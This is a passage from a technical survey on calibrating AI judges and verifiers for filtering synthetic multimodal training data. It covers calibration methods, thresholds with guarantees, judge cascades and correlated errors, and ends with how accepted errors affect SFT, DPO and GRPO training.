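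Both methods also work on multimodal models. *When to Act* (2026) applied them to a model that predicts a person's next action. Temperature scaling lowered ECE to 0.071, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.039, about a tenth of the original value, with almost no change in accuracy. The corrections use only confidences and labels, so they work the same way for a judge, although this model was not one.

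A single correction for a whole batch can't help when the same confidence corresponds to different chances of being correct for different items. In the earlier example, where bar charts and two-axis charts all got 90% confidence, correcting each type separately would give bar charts 99% and two-axis charts 81%, which changes the order of the batch. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this idea to groups that the developer hasn't named, as long as a numerical representation of the items reveals where the judge's errors differ. Such a correction can reverse individual verdicts, and the paper derives conditions under which it improves accuracy.

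The source of an error can matter as much as the type of item. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) argue that a single confidence score combines two different risks, misreading an image and reasoning badly about it. They use reinforcement learning to train models to state a separate confidence for each, and report better calibration across 13 benchmarks. This requires retraining the model, which takes much more work than temperature scaling.

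### Multimodal Bayesian prompt ensembles

A judge's verdict can change with the wording of the question. Averaging over several wordings makes the verdict more stable, but some wordings work better than others, and the best one may depend on the image. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, learn how much weight to give each wording for each kind of image. Their method, MMB, has five steps:

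1. The developer writes several versions of the judging question. Slyman and colleagues drew theirs from a pool of 100, which varied the judge's role (such as a photographer or landscape artist), the criteria and the order of the inputs.
2. A CLIP model converts unlabelled images into lists of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into groups of similar images. A new image can belong partly to several groups.
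3. People label a few comparisons by choosing the better of two images. The judge answers every version of the question for each comparison and gives a probability for each image.
4. An optimiser finds the weight of each wording in each group.
5. For a new comparison, the judge again answers every version, and the method averages the probabilities with the weights for that kind of image.

The weights maximise this objective:

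Σ_j Σ_z p(z|x_j) [Σ_a w_za log p(y_j*|x_j, a) − Σ_a w_za log w_za]

Here j is a labelled comparison with images x_j, z is a group, and a is a wording. p(z|x_j) is the degree to which the comparison belongs to the group, w_za is the weight of the wording in that group, and y_j* is the image that people preferred. The first term in the brackets rewards wordings that gave the preferred image a high probability. The second is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when the weights are equal, so it keeps all the weight from going to one wording on the basis of a few labels.

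Suppose a group has two labelled comparisons. Wording A assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to the preferred images, and wording B assigns 0.99 and 0.1. Each is right once, but B is much more confident in its mistake. The objective gives A about 66% of the weight and B 34%. If A assigns a probability of 0.7 to the first image in a new comparison and B assigns 0.95, the combined probability is 0.79.

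The printed objective includes the entropy term once per labelled comparison, so more labels make the weights more precise but don't concentrate them on one wording. Slyman and colleagues nevertheless state that with unlimited labels the method settles on the best wording for each group. That would require including the entropy term only once, as in the older text-only method they build on.

### What the prompt ensemble achieved

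Slyman and colleagues tested the method on HPSv2, a collection of human preferences between images generated from the same description. They used GPT-4o as the judge, 5 to 50 labelled comparisons to learn the weights, and 14,400 for testing. The table gives the results for ten wordings and 20 labels. F1 combines precision with the share of positive cases that the judge finds.

| Method | ECE | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
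|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random wording | 0.260 | 66.7% | 0.526 | 0.780 |
| Best single wording on the labels | 0.127 | 81.2% | 0.763 | 0.897 |
| Plain average of all wordings | 0.142 | 80.4% | 0.764 | 0.897 |
| Learned weights, same for all images | 0.114 | 81.0% | 0.753 | 0.897 |
| MMB | 0.091 | 82.0% | 0.778 | 0.900 |

MMB has 36% lower ECE and 1.8% higher F1 than plain averaging. It requires ten judge calls for every comparison instead of one. Learning the weights takes a second or two on a laptop once the images have been converted.

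It is less clear that grouping the images helped. ECE was 0.090 with four groups and 0.091 with 64. With 64 groups and only five labels, it was still 0.093, although most groups could not have had a labelled example. The gain may therefore come mainly from how the method spreads weight over the wordings. In the more favourable setting of 64 groups and 200 labels, some groups did match a suitable role, such as the landscape artist for pictures of fields.

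The evaluation also omits the simplest alternative, temperature scaling of the plain average with the same 20 labels. AUROC rose only from 0.897 to 0.900, so MMB ranks the comparisons hardly better than the plain average does, and temperature scaling might have achieved much of the improvement in calibration.

In a second test, Slyman and colleagues checked for demographic bias using images of people of different ages, genders and social backgrounds, with descriptions of occupations or studies. They paired images that shared a description and assumed that an unbiased judge would have no preference, so its confidence would be 50%. They learned the weights from pairs of original images and blurred or otherwise degraded copies.

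With ten wordings and 20 labels, average confidence was 83.9% for a random wording, 70.5% for MMB and 65.6% for the plain average, which came closest to the ideal. The test measures how strong the judge's preferences are but not whom they favour. A judge that preferred men every time with 60% confidence would score better than one with strong preferences unrelated to gender.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors may respond differently to changes in wording. The method also needs the probability of each answer, which many deployed models don't provide. Like a majority vote, it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

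### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates whether a judge's verdict is correct, using the judge's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an item). The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It adds almost no computation and doesn't change the judge.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested probes on text-only judges that reason before choosing between two responses. They trained each probe to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 labelled verdicts, using activations from a middle layer at the judge's last token. The table gives the ECE for a judge based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probe's training examples came from the two PPE datasets, not the other two benchmarks.

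| Test data | Stated confidence | Share of ten votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, objective correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe did well on JudgeBench but was the worst of the three on RewardBench, where the judge was right 94% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' caution, which leads them to underestimate the judge's accuracy on easy data. They suggest that such caution is useful where errors have serious consequences. But a data filter using such a probe would reject good items.

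The probes were well calibrated but not good at finding errors. Their AUROC on JudgeBench ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. For the Qwen judge, the probe scored 0.71 and stated confidence scored 0.69. Even this comparison favours the probes, since they used 4,000 labels and stated confidence used none. Isotonic regression on the stated confidence would have been a fairer baseline.

Researchers have used probes to predict whether a multimodal model's own answer is right, which is a different task from checking a judge's verdict. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 and 0.97 for two models and 0.74 for a third on questions about which objects an image contains. Results on other visual questions were mixed. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a very similar study, found that probes beat the model's output confidence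 in seven of 12 comparisons. *You Only Think Once* (2026) uses a single probe that takes both the model's activations and seven features of the answer's token probabilities.

Probes work only if the developer can access the model's activations, which rules out most commercial judges. The probe may also need retraining if the developer retrains or replaces the judge.

### Whether a correction holds on new data

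A correction learned on one kind of data may fail on another. The most detailed test so far is *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, September 2026), an audit that covers only text judges. Thirteen judges rated answers to eight tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and coding. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and a small model's answer, and stated a probability that the small model's answer was correct.

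Afrin and Shihab fitted each correction on one task and tested it on another, for 1,176 transfers in all. The table covers the 448 transfers with the eight main judges, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters. A transfer counts as worse if the correction raised the Brier score on the new task.

| Correction | Labels | Mean change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one old task | −0.147 | 13% |
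| Platt scaling | 24 from one old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Beta calibration, a more flexible formula | 24 from one old task | −0.046 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from one old task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling, old labels reweighted | 24 from one old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, adjusted for a new share of correct answers | 24 from one old task | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 168 from seven old tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
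| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise that the harm was 9% for temperature scaling with new labels and 34% for Platt scaling with old ones, but this comparison changes both the method and the labels. New labels cut the harm from Platt scaling from 34% to 12%. They cut the harm from temperature scaling only from 13% to 9%, a difference well within the margin of error. With so few labels, choosing the simpler method, temperature scaling, mattered about as much as having labels from the right task.

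The improvements also started from a poor average Brier score of 0.414, whereas a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25. Temperature scaling with new labels lowered the average to about 0.243, so much of the improvement came from pulling extreme scores towards the middle.

The judge with the best uncorrected confidence depended more on new labels than the smaller judges did. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling with old labels made 55% of transfers worse, while new labels lowered the Brier score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the audit, had the best uncorrected Brier score, 0.232. Platt scaling with old labels raised its score by 0.052 on average, while using 16 new labels lowered it by the same amount without making any transfer worse. One judge isn't enough to establish a trend, but a correction can do more harm when the original confidence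 is good.

The audit also tested whether a developer can predict failure from the difference in accuracy between the old task and the new one. The correlation between this difference and the harm from Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. A theoretical example shows why accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated on the old task, where it gives half the items 25% confidence and the other half 75%. On the new task, 75% of the low-confidence items are correct and 25% of the high-confidence items are. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but the calibration error on the new one is 0.5.

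Unlabelled data can't solve this problem in general, because two new tasks may produce identical items and scores but have different shares of correct answers. Any correction based only on the items and scores would be the same for both. Reweighting the old examples to resemble the new ones failed here because the tasks had almost no overlap, but it worked in an artificial test where the old examples covered the new data.

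Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical test to show when a correction has failed. The test is valid, but it detects only 13% of failures with 1,024 labels from the new task.

A better-calibrated score also led to worse decisions when the threshold stayed the same. Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.5. Platt scaling with labels from the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728 on their scale.

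Each task had only 40 items, which were labeled by automatic rules, and a small model decided doubtful cases for two tasks. The judges also had a reference answer, which a data filter often lacks. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to image data, but other studies also find that corrections transfer unreliably. Ma and colleagues report that a correction may transfer from one dataset to another but not in the opposite direction. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which unusual or degraded images led multimodal models to give confident wrong answers, and temperature scaling helped only partly.

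Confidence estimates based on a model's internal activations can also fail when the data changes. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested several ways to predict whether a model's verdict on a program is right. None transferred reliably between two programming benchmarks. Between programming languages, a probe limited to the activations that control the verdict worked best for one model. The researchers found those activations by copying activations from one input to another and checking whether the verdict changed. No method stood out for the second model.

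### When to collect new labels

A developer should collect new labels after changing the judge, the wording of its question, the generator or the type of item. A new generator can make the verifier's confidence wrong even if the verifier is as accurate as before. In the first section's example, switching to a worse generator cut precision from 91% to 66%, so a confidence of 91% in an accepted item would then be far too high.

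Checking a small random sample by hand can show whether an old correction still works on a new batch from the same pipeline. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and the share of good items. Suppose the corrected confidence averages 82% over a new batch, but people find only 65 good items in a random sample of 100. The sample's margin of error is about 9 points, so the 17-point difference means the correction needs refitting.

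A small difference doesn't prove that the correction works, because opposite errors can cancel out. The developer should also check each type of item and the most confident items separately. If the Brier score on the new labels is higher with the old correction than without it, the correction is making the scores worse.

With up to about 100 new labels, temperature scaling is the safest choice. Isotonic regression becomes worth trying with several hundred labels, including plenty for bad items, but the developer has to test the result on separate labels. If no new labels are available, a temperature fitted on several earlier tasks is a better guess than a flexible correction fitted on one task. In that case, the developer can still use the scores to rank items but can't treat them as probabilities.

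## Deciding what to accept, reject or review

Once every item has a confidence score, the developer needs a rule for turning scores into decisions. One option is a fixed threshold, which accepts every item above a set confidence. Another is a fixed share, which accepts the same proportion of every batch, such as the highest-scoring half.

### Fixed thresholds and fixed shares

Applying a fixed confidence threshold relies on calibration because it treats confidence as a probability, whereas selecting a fixed share of the items uses only their ranking by confidence. In the 400 labelled items from the section on error rates, the stated confidence was too high but the ranking was sound.

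| Items accepted | Coverage | Average stated confidence | Precision | Good items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top group | 25% | 98% | 85% | 195 of 280 |
| Top two groups | 50% | 94% | 80% | 120 of 280 |
| Top three groups | 75% | 88% | 75% | 55 of 280 |
| All | 100% | 81% | 70% | 0 |

Only 80% of the items with a stated confidence of at least 0.90 are good, so a developer who accepts them all will miss a target of 90% precision. After correction, no items meet the same threshold, which is the right result because no row in the table reaches 90%.

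Accepting a fixed share of items avoids this mistake but doesn't adjust for changes in quality. If only 160 of the next 400 items are good, the top half can be at most 80% good, even with a perfect ranking. A threshold would accept fewer items from such a batch, as long as the confidence was still calibrated.

Multimodal judges seem better suited to accepting a fixed share of examples than to applying a score cutoff. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges' scores for answers about images with human ratings from 1 to 5. The judges' scores matched the human ratings exactly only 32% to 34% of the time, and were too high for bad answers and too low for excellent ones. LLaVA-Critic, for example, gave an average of 2.7 to answers that people rated 1 and 4.3 to answers that people rated 5.

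On chart questions, LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated better with human ratings (0.51) than on any of the other 13 tasks. But an interval wide enough to contain the human rating 90% of the time covered about three of the scale's four points. A rule such as "accept 4 and above" is therefore risky for charts. Keeping the top-scoring share of answers is safer, although with a correlation of 0.51 the ranking is far from perfect. Some of the uncertainty comes from the human ratings, because only one person rated each answer.

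### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold set using labelled data can still be unsafe. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested several ways of setting one for text-only judges that choose the better of two responses. When they assumed GPT-4-turbo's confidence was calibrated, accepted verdicts reached the target level of agreement with people in 42% of 1,000 random splits of one dataset, and in under 3% of splits of two others. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled sample worked only about half the time for GPT-4-turbo, because a threshold that just meets the target on a sample will often miss it on new data.

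Their own method leaves a margin for chance:

1. People label a random sample, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each item.
2. Starting from a high threshold, the developer counts the errors among the accepted verdicts and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ.
3. If the limit is no higher than the tolerated error rate α, the developer lowers the threshold and repeats the test. At the first failure, the developer stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

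With probability at least 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − α of the accepted verdicts will then agree with people. In the 400-item example with δ = 10%, the upper limit on the error rate is about 21% for the top group, 24% for the top two and 28% for the top three. A developer who tolerates 25% errors can accept the top two groups, but one who tolerates 20% can't accept even the top group, although only 15% of its labelled items are bad. Strict targets need many labels, since guaranteeing at most 5% errors with δ = 10% requires at least 45 accepted items in the sample, even if none of them is an error.

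The guarantee requires the labelled items to be a random sample from the same source as the items the judge will filter. It covers agreement with the majority of annotators, not errors that people also miss. It also applies to the accepted items as a whole, so the error rate on a subset, such as two-axis charts, could be much higher. Jung and colleagues also assume that errors become more common as the threshold falls. If the most confident verdicts are the most often wrong, as with GPT-4o's answers on MMMU-Pro, the method may stop at the first threshold and accept nothing.

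In one test, Jung and colleagues set thresholds on responses from some chatbots and applied them to responses from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. The change was mild because all the responses came from the same collection of conversations. Afrin and Shihab's results suggest that a change of task would be harder to handle.

### What a stricter rule removes

Coverage falls quickly as the target for agreement rises. In the test with different chatbots, the judges decided 91% of cases at a target of 75%, 55% at 85%, and 32% at 90%.

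In Jung and colleagues' study, the cases that the judges left undecided were also harder for people. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on cases the judges decided, compared with 82% on undecided cases. Some of the undecided cases were probably too ambiguous to be useful, but excluding them all will leave fewer difficult examples in the training set.

Good calibration doesn't prevent this. Suppose a batch has 900 ordinary charts, all with 90% confidence, and 100 two-axis charts, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%, and all these probabilities are correct. A threshold of 80% keeps every ordinary chart but rejects 50 two-axis charts, 30 of which have good answers. The filter therefore discards 40% of the good two-axis items. If the learner most needs practice on two-axis charts, filtering may make the dataset less useful even though it raises the share of correct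 answers.

A developer can limit the loss by keeping a fixed share of each type. But the examples kept from a hard type may still be mostly wrong. Reviewing the rare types by hand avoids having to choose between losing them and accepting their errors.

Calibrating separately for different groups of tasks can also help. Kumar and colleagues divided their 14 tasks into easy, medium and hard groups and calculated the intervals within each. This made the intervals 17% narrower for easy tasks. For hard tasks, it made them slightly wider, and the share of intervals containing the human rating rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. Each group needs its own labels, which are hardest to collect for rare types.

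### Where human reviews help most

A developer can send some items to human reviewers instead of accepting or rejecting them all automatically. In the 400-item example, the developer could accept the top group, have people check the next group, and reject the rest. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they keep the 75 good items in the second group and remove the 25 bad ones. After 100 reviews, the accepted set contains 160 good items and 15 bad ones, a precision of about 91%. Accepting both groups unchecked gives the same 160 good items but 40 bad ones.

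Real reviewers make mistakes, and the table shows how much these matter.

| Good items that reviewers approve | Bad items that reviewers approve | Good items in the dataset | Bad items in the dataset | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 160 | 15 | 91% |
| 96% | 8% | 157 | 17 | 90% |
| 88% | 40% | 151 | 25 | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Occasional reviewer mistakes hardly change the result, because most of the remaining errors come from the group that nobody reviews. The worst case here is that reviewers approve everything, which is more likely if they see the verifier's 90% confidence and trust it.

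Which items are worth reviewing depends on the costs. Suppose a good item adds 1 unit of value to the dataset, a bad one does 4 units of harm, and a review costs 0.7 units. For an item with probability c of being good, the average value of each option is:

accept: c − 4(1 − c)

review: c − 0.7

reject: 0

It is best to reject items with a probability below 0.7, review those between 0.7 and 0.825, and accept those above 0.825. With the corrected probabilities of 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, the developer would accept the first group, review the second and reject the other two, as in the plan above. With the uncorrected probabilities, the developer would accept the second group unchecked and review the third. That would also take 100 reviews, but the dataset would contain 225 good items and 40 bad ones, for a precision of 85%. The hardest number to estimate is the harm from a bad item, which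 depends on how the learner trains on it.

### Escalating to a costlier judge

Sending every uncertain item to a person is expensive, so a developer can try a better judge first. Jung and colleagues started with the small open model Mistral-7B. If its confidence was too low, the case went to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if needed, to GPT-4-turbo. If confidence was too low at every stage, the case stayed undecided.

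The guarantee procedure sets a separate threshold for each judge. The developer calibrates each threshold only on labelled cases that the earlier judges left undecided, because those are the cases that judge will receive. The developer also divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among the judges, so the chance that at least one judge misses its target is at most δ.

With a target of 85% agreement with people, the three judges decided 63% of the cases in a collection of chatbot conversations and met the target in 91% of runs. GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of these verdicts. When it judged every case alone, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

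The savings depend on how the judges compute confidence. Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times, with different examples of human preferences, and averaged the probabilities. With five prompts, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo for one verdict per case. With one prompt, it cost 0.66 times as much as that baseline and decided 61% of the cases, only two percentage points fewer than with five.

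A cascade can leave too many items for people to review. With 63% coverage, 370,000 of a million items would remain undecided, and the developer would have to discard most of them. The cascade also escalates only the cases where the cheap judge is uncertain, so if that judge confidently misreads a chart, the better judge never checks it. Starting with the better judge is safer for types of image that the cheap judge often misreads.

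*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the approach to several candidate answers. The method first narrows them to a shortlist that very probably contains the one people would prefer. It then selects an answer only if the choice passes a second statistical test, and otherwise abstains or escalates.

### Requiring support from several judges

Judges can also work in parallel. To build the R1-SyntheticVL training set, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet attempt each generated problem. They dropped a problem as faulty if no model reached the stored answer. They considered problems that only some of the models solved to be the most valuable, and used them to guide further generation.

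This rule is lenient because a stricter one would filter out hard problems. The table shows how likely an item is to pass stricter versions if the four attempts are independent. A judge reaches the stored answer 90% of the time for an easy item, 20% for a hard one and 10% for an item whose stored answer is wrong.

| Matches required | Easy, correct | Hard, correct | Wrong stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
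| At least 1 of 4 | 99.99% | 59% | 34% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 99.6% | 18% | 5% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 95% | 3% | 0.4% |
| All 4 | 66% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Requiring two matches instead of one removes most of the wrong answers that would otherwise pass, but also most of the hard problems. Requiring only one match still removes 41% of the hard problems.

The attempts in R1-SyntheticVL are not independent, because the same four models also generate the problems. One matching attempt is enough to accept an answer, so a wrong answer can pass if the model that produced it repeats its mistake. DeepSeek-R1 is text-only, so a match from it is not evidence that the drawing is right.

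Adding this judging step raised the trained model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, from 73.0 to 74.6. Zhang and colleagues don't report in their main results how many of the dropped problems were faulty rather than just hard, so the gain doesn't show how accurate the filter is.

Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, require judges to be confident and also to agree with one another. Their method checks the steps of a model's reasoning about an image while the model is answering, so it has not been a filter for training data. Three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B score each step from 0 to 1. One checks it against the image, one checks its logic, and one checks its relevance to the question. The method then moves each score towards the others:

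adjusted score = (mean of the other adjusted scores + λ × original score) / (1 + λ)

A higher λ keeps the adjusted score closer to the original. λ is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the relevance judge. A step passes if the mean adjusted score is above 0.6 and the average distance from that mean is below 0.1.

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 become about 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77. The mean is 0.71, but the average distance is 0.11, so the step fails. Three scores of 0.7 pass. Sinha and colleagues state that the adjustment never changes the mean, but this is generally true only if λ is the same for all judges. In their example, the mean rises from 0.70 to 0.71. If the visual judge had given the 0.3, the mean would have fallen to 0.66.

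VERDICT raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 66.3% to 70.2%. Choosing the candidate step with the highest mean score from the same three judges reached 68.7%, so most of the gain came from having the judges. The confidence threshold worked poorly on 3DSRBench, where nearly switching it off raised accuracy from 59.0% to 68.7%. A threshold of 0.6 worked best on the other five benchmarks.

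Disagreement is useful for deciding what to send to a person, but agreement is weaker evidence that a step is correct. If all three copies misread the electricity chart and give "July" a score of 0.9, the mean is 0.9 and the distance is zero, so the step passes easily. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### When judges make the same mistake

Shared mistakes can make a larger committee worse than a single judge. Suppose a committee checks the earlier batch of 1,000 chart questions, 400 of which have wrong answers. Each judge accepts 90% of good items and 30% of bad ones, and an item passes only if every judge accepts it. In one case, all the judges' mistakes are independent. In the other, every judge misreads the same 80 charts and accepts the wrong answers, while all other mistakes are independent.

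| Number of judges | Good items accepted | Bad items, independent mistakes | Precision | Bad items, shared mistakes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 120 | 82% | 120 | 82% |
| 3 | 437 | 11 | 98% | 81 | 84% |
| 5 | 354 | 1 | 99.7% | 80 | 82% |
| 10 | 209 | 0 | 100% | 80 | 72% |

With shared mistakes, extra judges keep rejecting good items but can't remove the last 80 bad ones. Ten judges therefore do worse than one.

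The best measurements of shared errors among model judges come from text-only judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if judges of this quality made errors independently. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. People also disagree on many of the items, so unanimity may be more reliable on clearer tasks.

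Kohli summarises the dependence as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the panel has about 2.2 effective votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would have only 2.6.

Newer and more accurate judges still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On one benchmark, each chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

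Adding weaker open models and three Gemini models to the panel raised the number of effective votes to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a second benchmark, the larger panel scored 71.3% and the smaller one 68.0%. The number of effective votes measures redundancy and doesn't predict accuracy. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with images, where combining three judges gave wider intervals than using the best one alone.

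Hossain and colleagues also tried giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to make the same errors. One of their filters ranks items by the number of judges that support the majority verdict, divided by the square root of the sum of all entries in those judges' error-correlation matrix. An item supported by three judges with pairwise correlations of 0.56 scores 1.19, which is lower than the 1.41 for an item supported by two uncorrelated judges. No filter was best for every pattern of shared errors, and when a selection method chose among them for eight other datasets, it always chose a plain majority vote. They kept the same number of items with every filter, so a filter couldn't look better just by being stricter.

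Agreement can still work well when the label and the judges draw on different evidence. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) checked synthetic labels for 12,726 product descriptions with seven models and three prompts each. The labels came from the generation process, which had deliberately changed product details, so they did not depend on the judges. An item passed when the majority of its 21 verdicts matched the label, and experts reviewed the other 11.1%.

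The judges had only about 2.6 effective votes, but an expert who checked 400 of the accepted items overturned just 12. None came from the 100 unanimous cases, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of nearly 4%. An audit should include unanimous acceptances, because reviewing only disagreements would never uncover a mistake that all the judges share. The judges' verdicts cost about $290, not counting the experts' time. For charts, ChartVerse's code-computed answers offer a similar separation if the judges read only the image.

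## How accepted errors change the trained model

Every acceptance rule lets some wrong items into the training set. Their effect on the model depends on the training method and on whether the verifier's other mistakes bias it in the same direction.

### One wrong answer in three kinds of training

Suppose the electricity chart shows the widest gap in August, but the verifier accepts the answer "July". Before training, the learner assigns a probability of 60% to "August", 30% to "July" and 10% to all other months combined.

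In supervised fine-tuning, the learner trains to reproduce "July". If each month is a single token, one training step on the wrong item raises the score for "July" in proportion to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and lowers the score for "August" in proportion to its probability, 0.6. A correct version of the item would raise the score for "August" in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The wrong item changes this learner's scores more than a correct one would, and three correct items are needed to cancel the effect of two wrong ones on "August". If the item includes an explanation, the learner also trains to describe the two lines incorrectly.

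In preference training, the damage from an accepted error depends on the answer it is paired with. If the verifier scores "July" above the correct answer, "August", the pair is a preference reversal, and training makes the correct answer less likely relative to the wrong one. If it scores "July" above "October", which is also wrong, training still makes "July" more likely, but only relative to another wrong answer.

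In reinforcement learning with GRPO, a wrong stored answer can be worse for the learner than a lenient reward model. Suppose the correct answer is "August", and the learner answers "August" three times and "July" once. With correct rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each "August" has an advantage of +0.58 and "July" has −1.73. If the dataset stores "July" as the answer, the rewards become 0, 0, 0 and 1, and every advantage changes sign. If a lenient reward model accepts both months, all four rewards are 1, the advantages are zero, and the group has no effect on the learner.

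Reinforcement learning can also repeat a mistake. A wrong fine-tuning example remains one among many, but a model that is rewarded for wrongly answering "July" will give that answer more often and be rewarded again.

### Preference reversals

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairwise loss as a reward model, but computes the scores from the learner's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

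Δ = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

Here x is the image and question, y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability that the learner gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the learner, usually made before training. Δ measures how far training has already moved the learner towards the preferred response, and β sets the scale. One training step moves the learner's parameters in the direction

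βσ(−βΔ) × [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

where ∇log π is the change in the parameters that raises the probability of a response fastest.

Lin (2026) shows in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* that, at the start of training, a reversed pair produces exactly the opposite of the correct update. The learner and its frozen copy are identical at that point, so Δ is 0 and σ(0) is one half, whichever response is marked as better. Swapping the two responses therefore changes only the sign of the bracket.

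Later in training, a reversed pair can do more than cancel a correct one. If the learner has already moved towards the correct order by Δ, a reversed pair pushes e^(βΔ) times as hard as a correct pair. For example, if training has made "August" ten times as likely as before and "July" a tenth as likely, Δ is about 4.6. With β = 0.1, which Lin used, the reversed pair pushes about 1.6 times as hard.

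If reversals happen at random to a share ρ of otherwise identical pairs, the average update is

(1 − ρ)g* + ρ(−g*) = (1 − 2ρ)g*

where g* is the correct update. At ρ = 12%, the signal keeps 76% of its strength. At 50% it disappears, and beyond that the learner trains in the wrong direction. This is the same majority rule that gave the breakdown point for two classes. Below 50%, a developer can make up for the lost strength with more pairs or larger steps, because the average update still points the right way.

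Systematic reversals change the direction of the update. Suppose 80% of pairs are about ordinary charts and 20% about two-axis charts, and that, for simplicity, the two skills depend on separate parameters. The correct update is 0.8 for ordinary charts and 0.2 for two-axis charts. The table shows what happens when the verifier reverses 15% of all pairs.

| Reversals | Update for ordinary charts | Update for two-axis charts |
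|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 15% of pairs, at random | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 15% of pairs, all about two-axis charts | 0.80 | −0.10 |

In the last row, the update is almost as long as the correct one but points about 21 degrees away from it. The learner gets better at ordinary charts and worse at two-axis charts, and more data of the same kind makes both changes larger. Overall accuracy may even rise. Systematic errors can also teach the learner something that no correct pair contains. If a judge reverses pairs whenever the wrong answer has the more fluent explanation, every reversal pushes the learner towards fluent explanations.

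### A verifier that helped on one benchmark and not on another

Lin tested whether a verifier that produces good training pairs for one task does so for another. The learner answered each question four times, and a verifier scored the responses using the image and the question but not the right answer. The learner then trained with DPO on pairs made of the highest-scoring response, marked as preferred, and the lowest-scoring one, marked as rejected. The learners were the open models Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and the verifiers were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

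On MathVista, Lin trained only Qwen3-VL-4B with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 75.0% on the 500 training questions and from 65.0% to 73.0% on 300 held-out questions, even though the model was given no right answers.

Lin used 700 questions from MMMU, which covers 30 subjects, for training, kept 200 for testing, and tried all six combinations of learner and verifier. On average, accuracy on the training prompts rose by 3.52 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.42 points. Lin calls this silent negative transfer, because a developer who looked only at the training prompts would conclude that the method had worked.

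The table gives held-out accuracy on MMMU in percent. "Filtered pairs" refers to Lin's remedy, and "correct preferences" refers to pairs ordered by the right answers.

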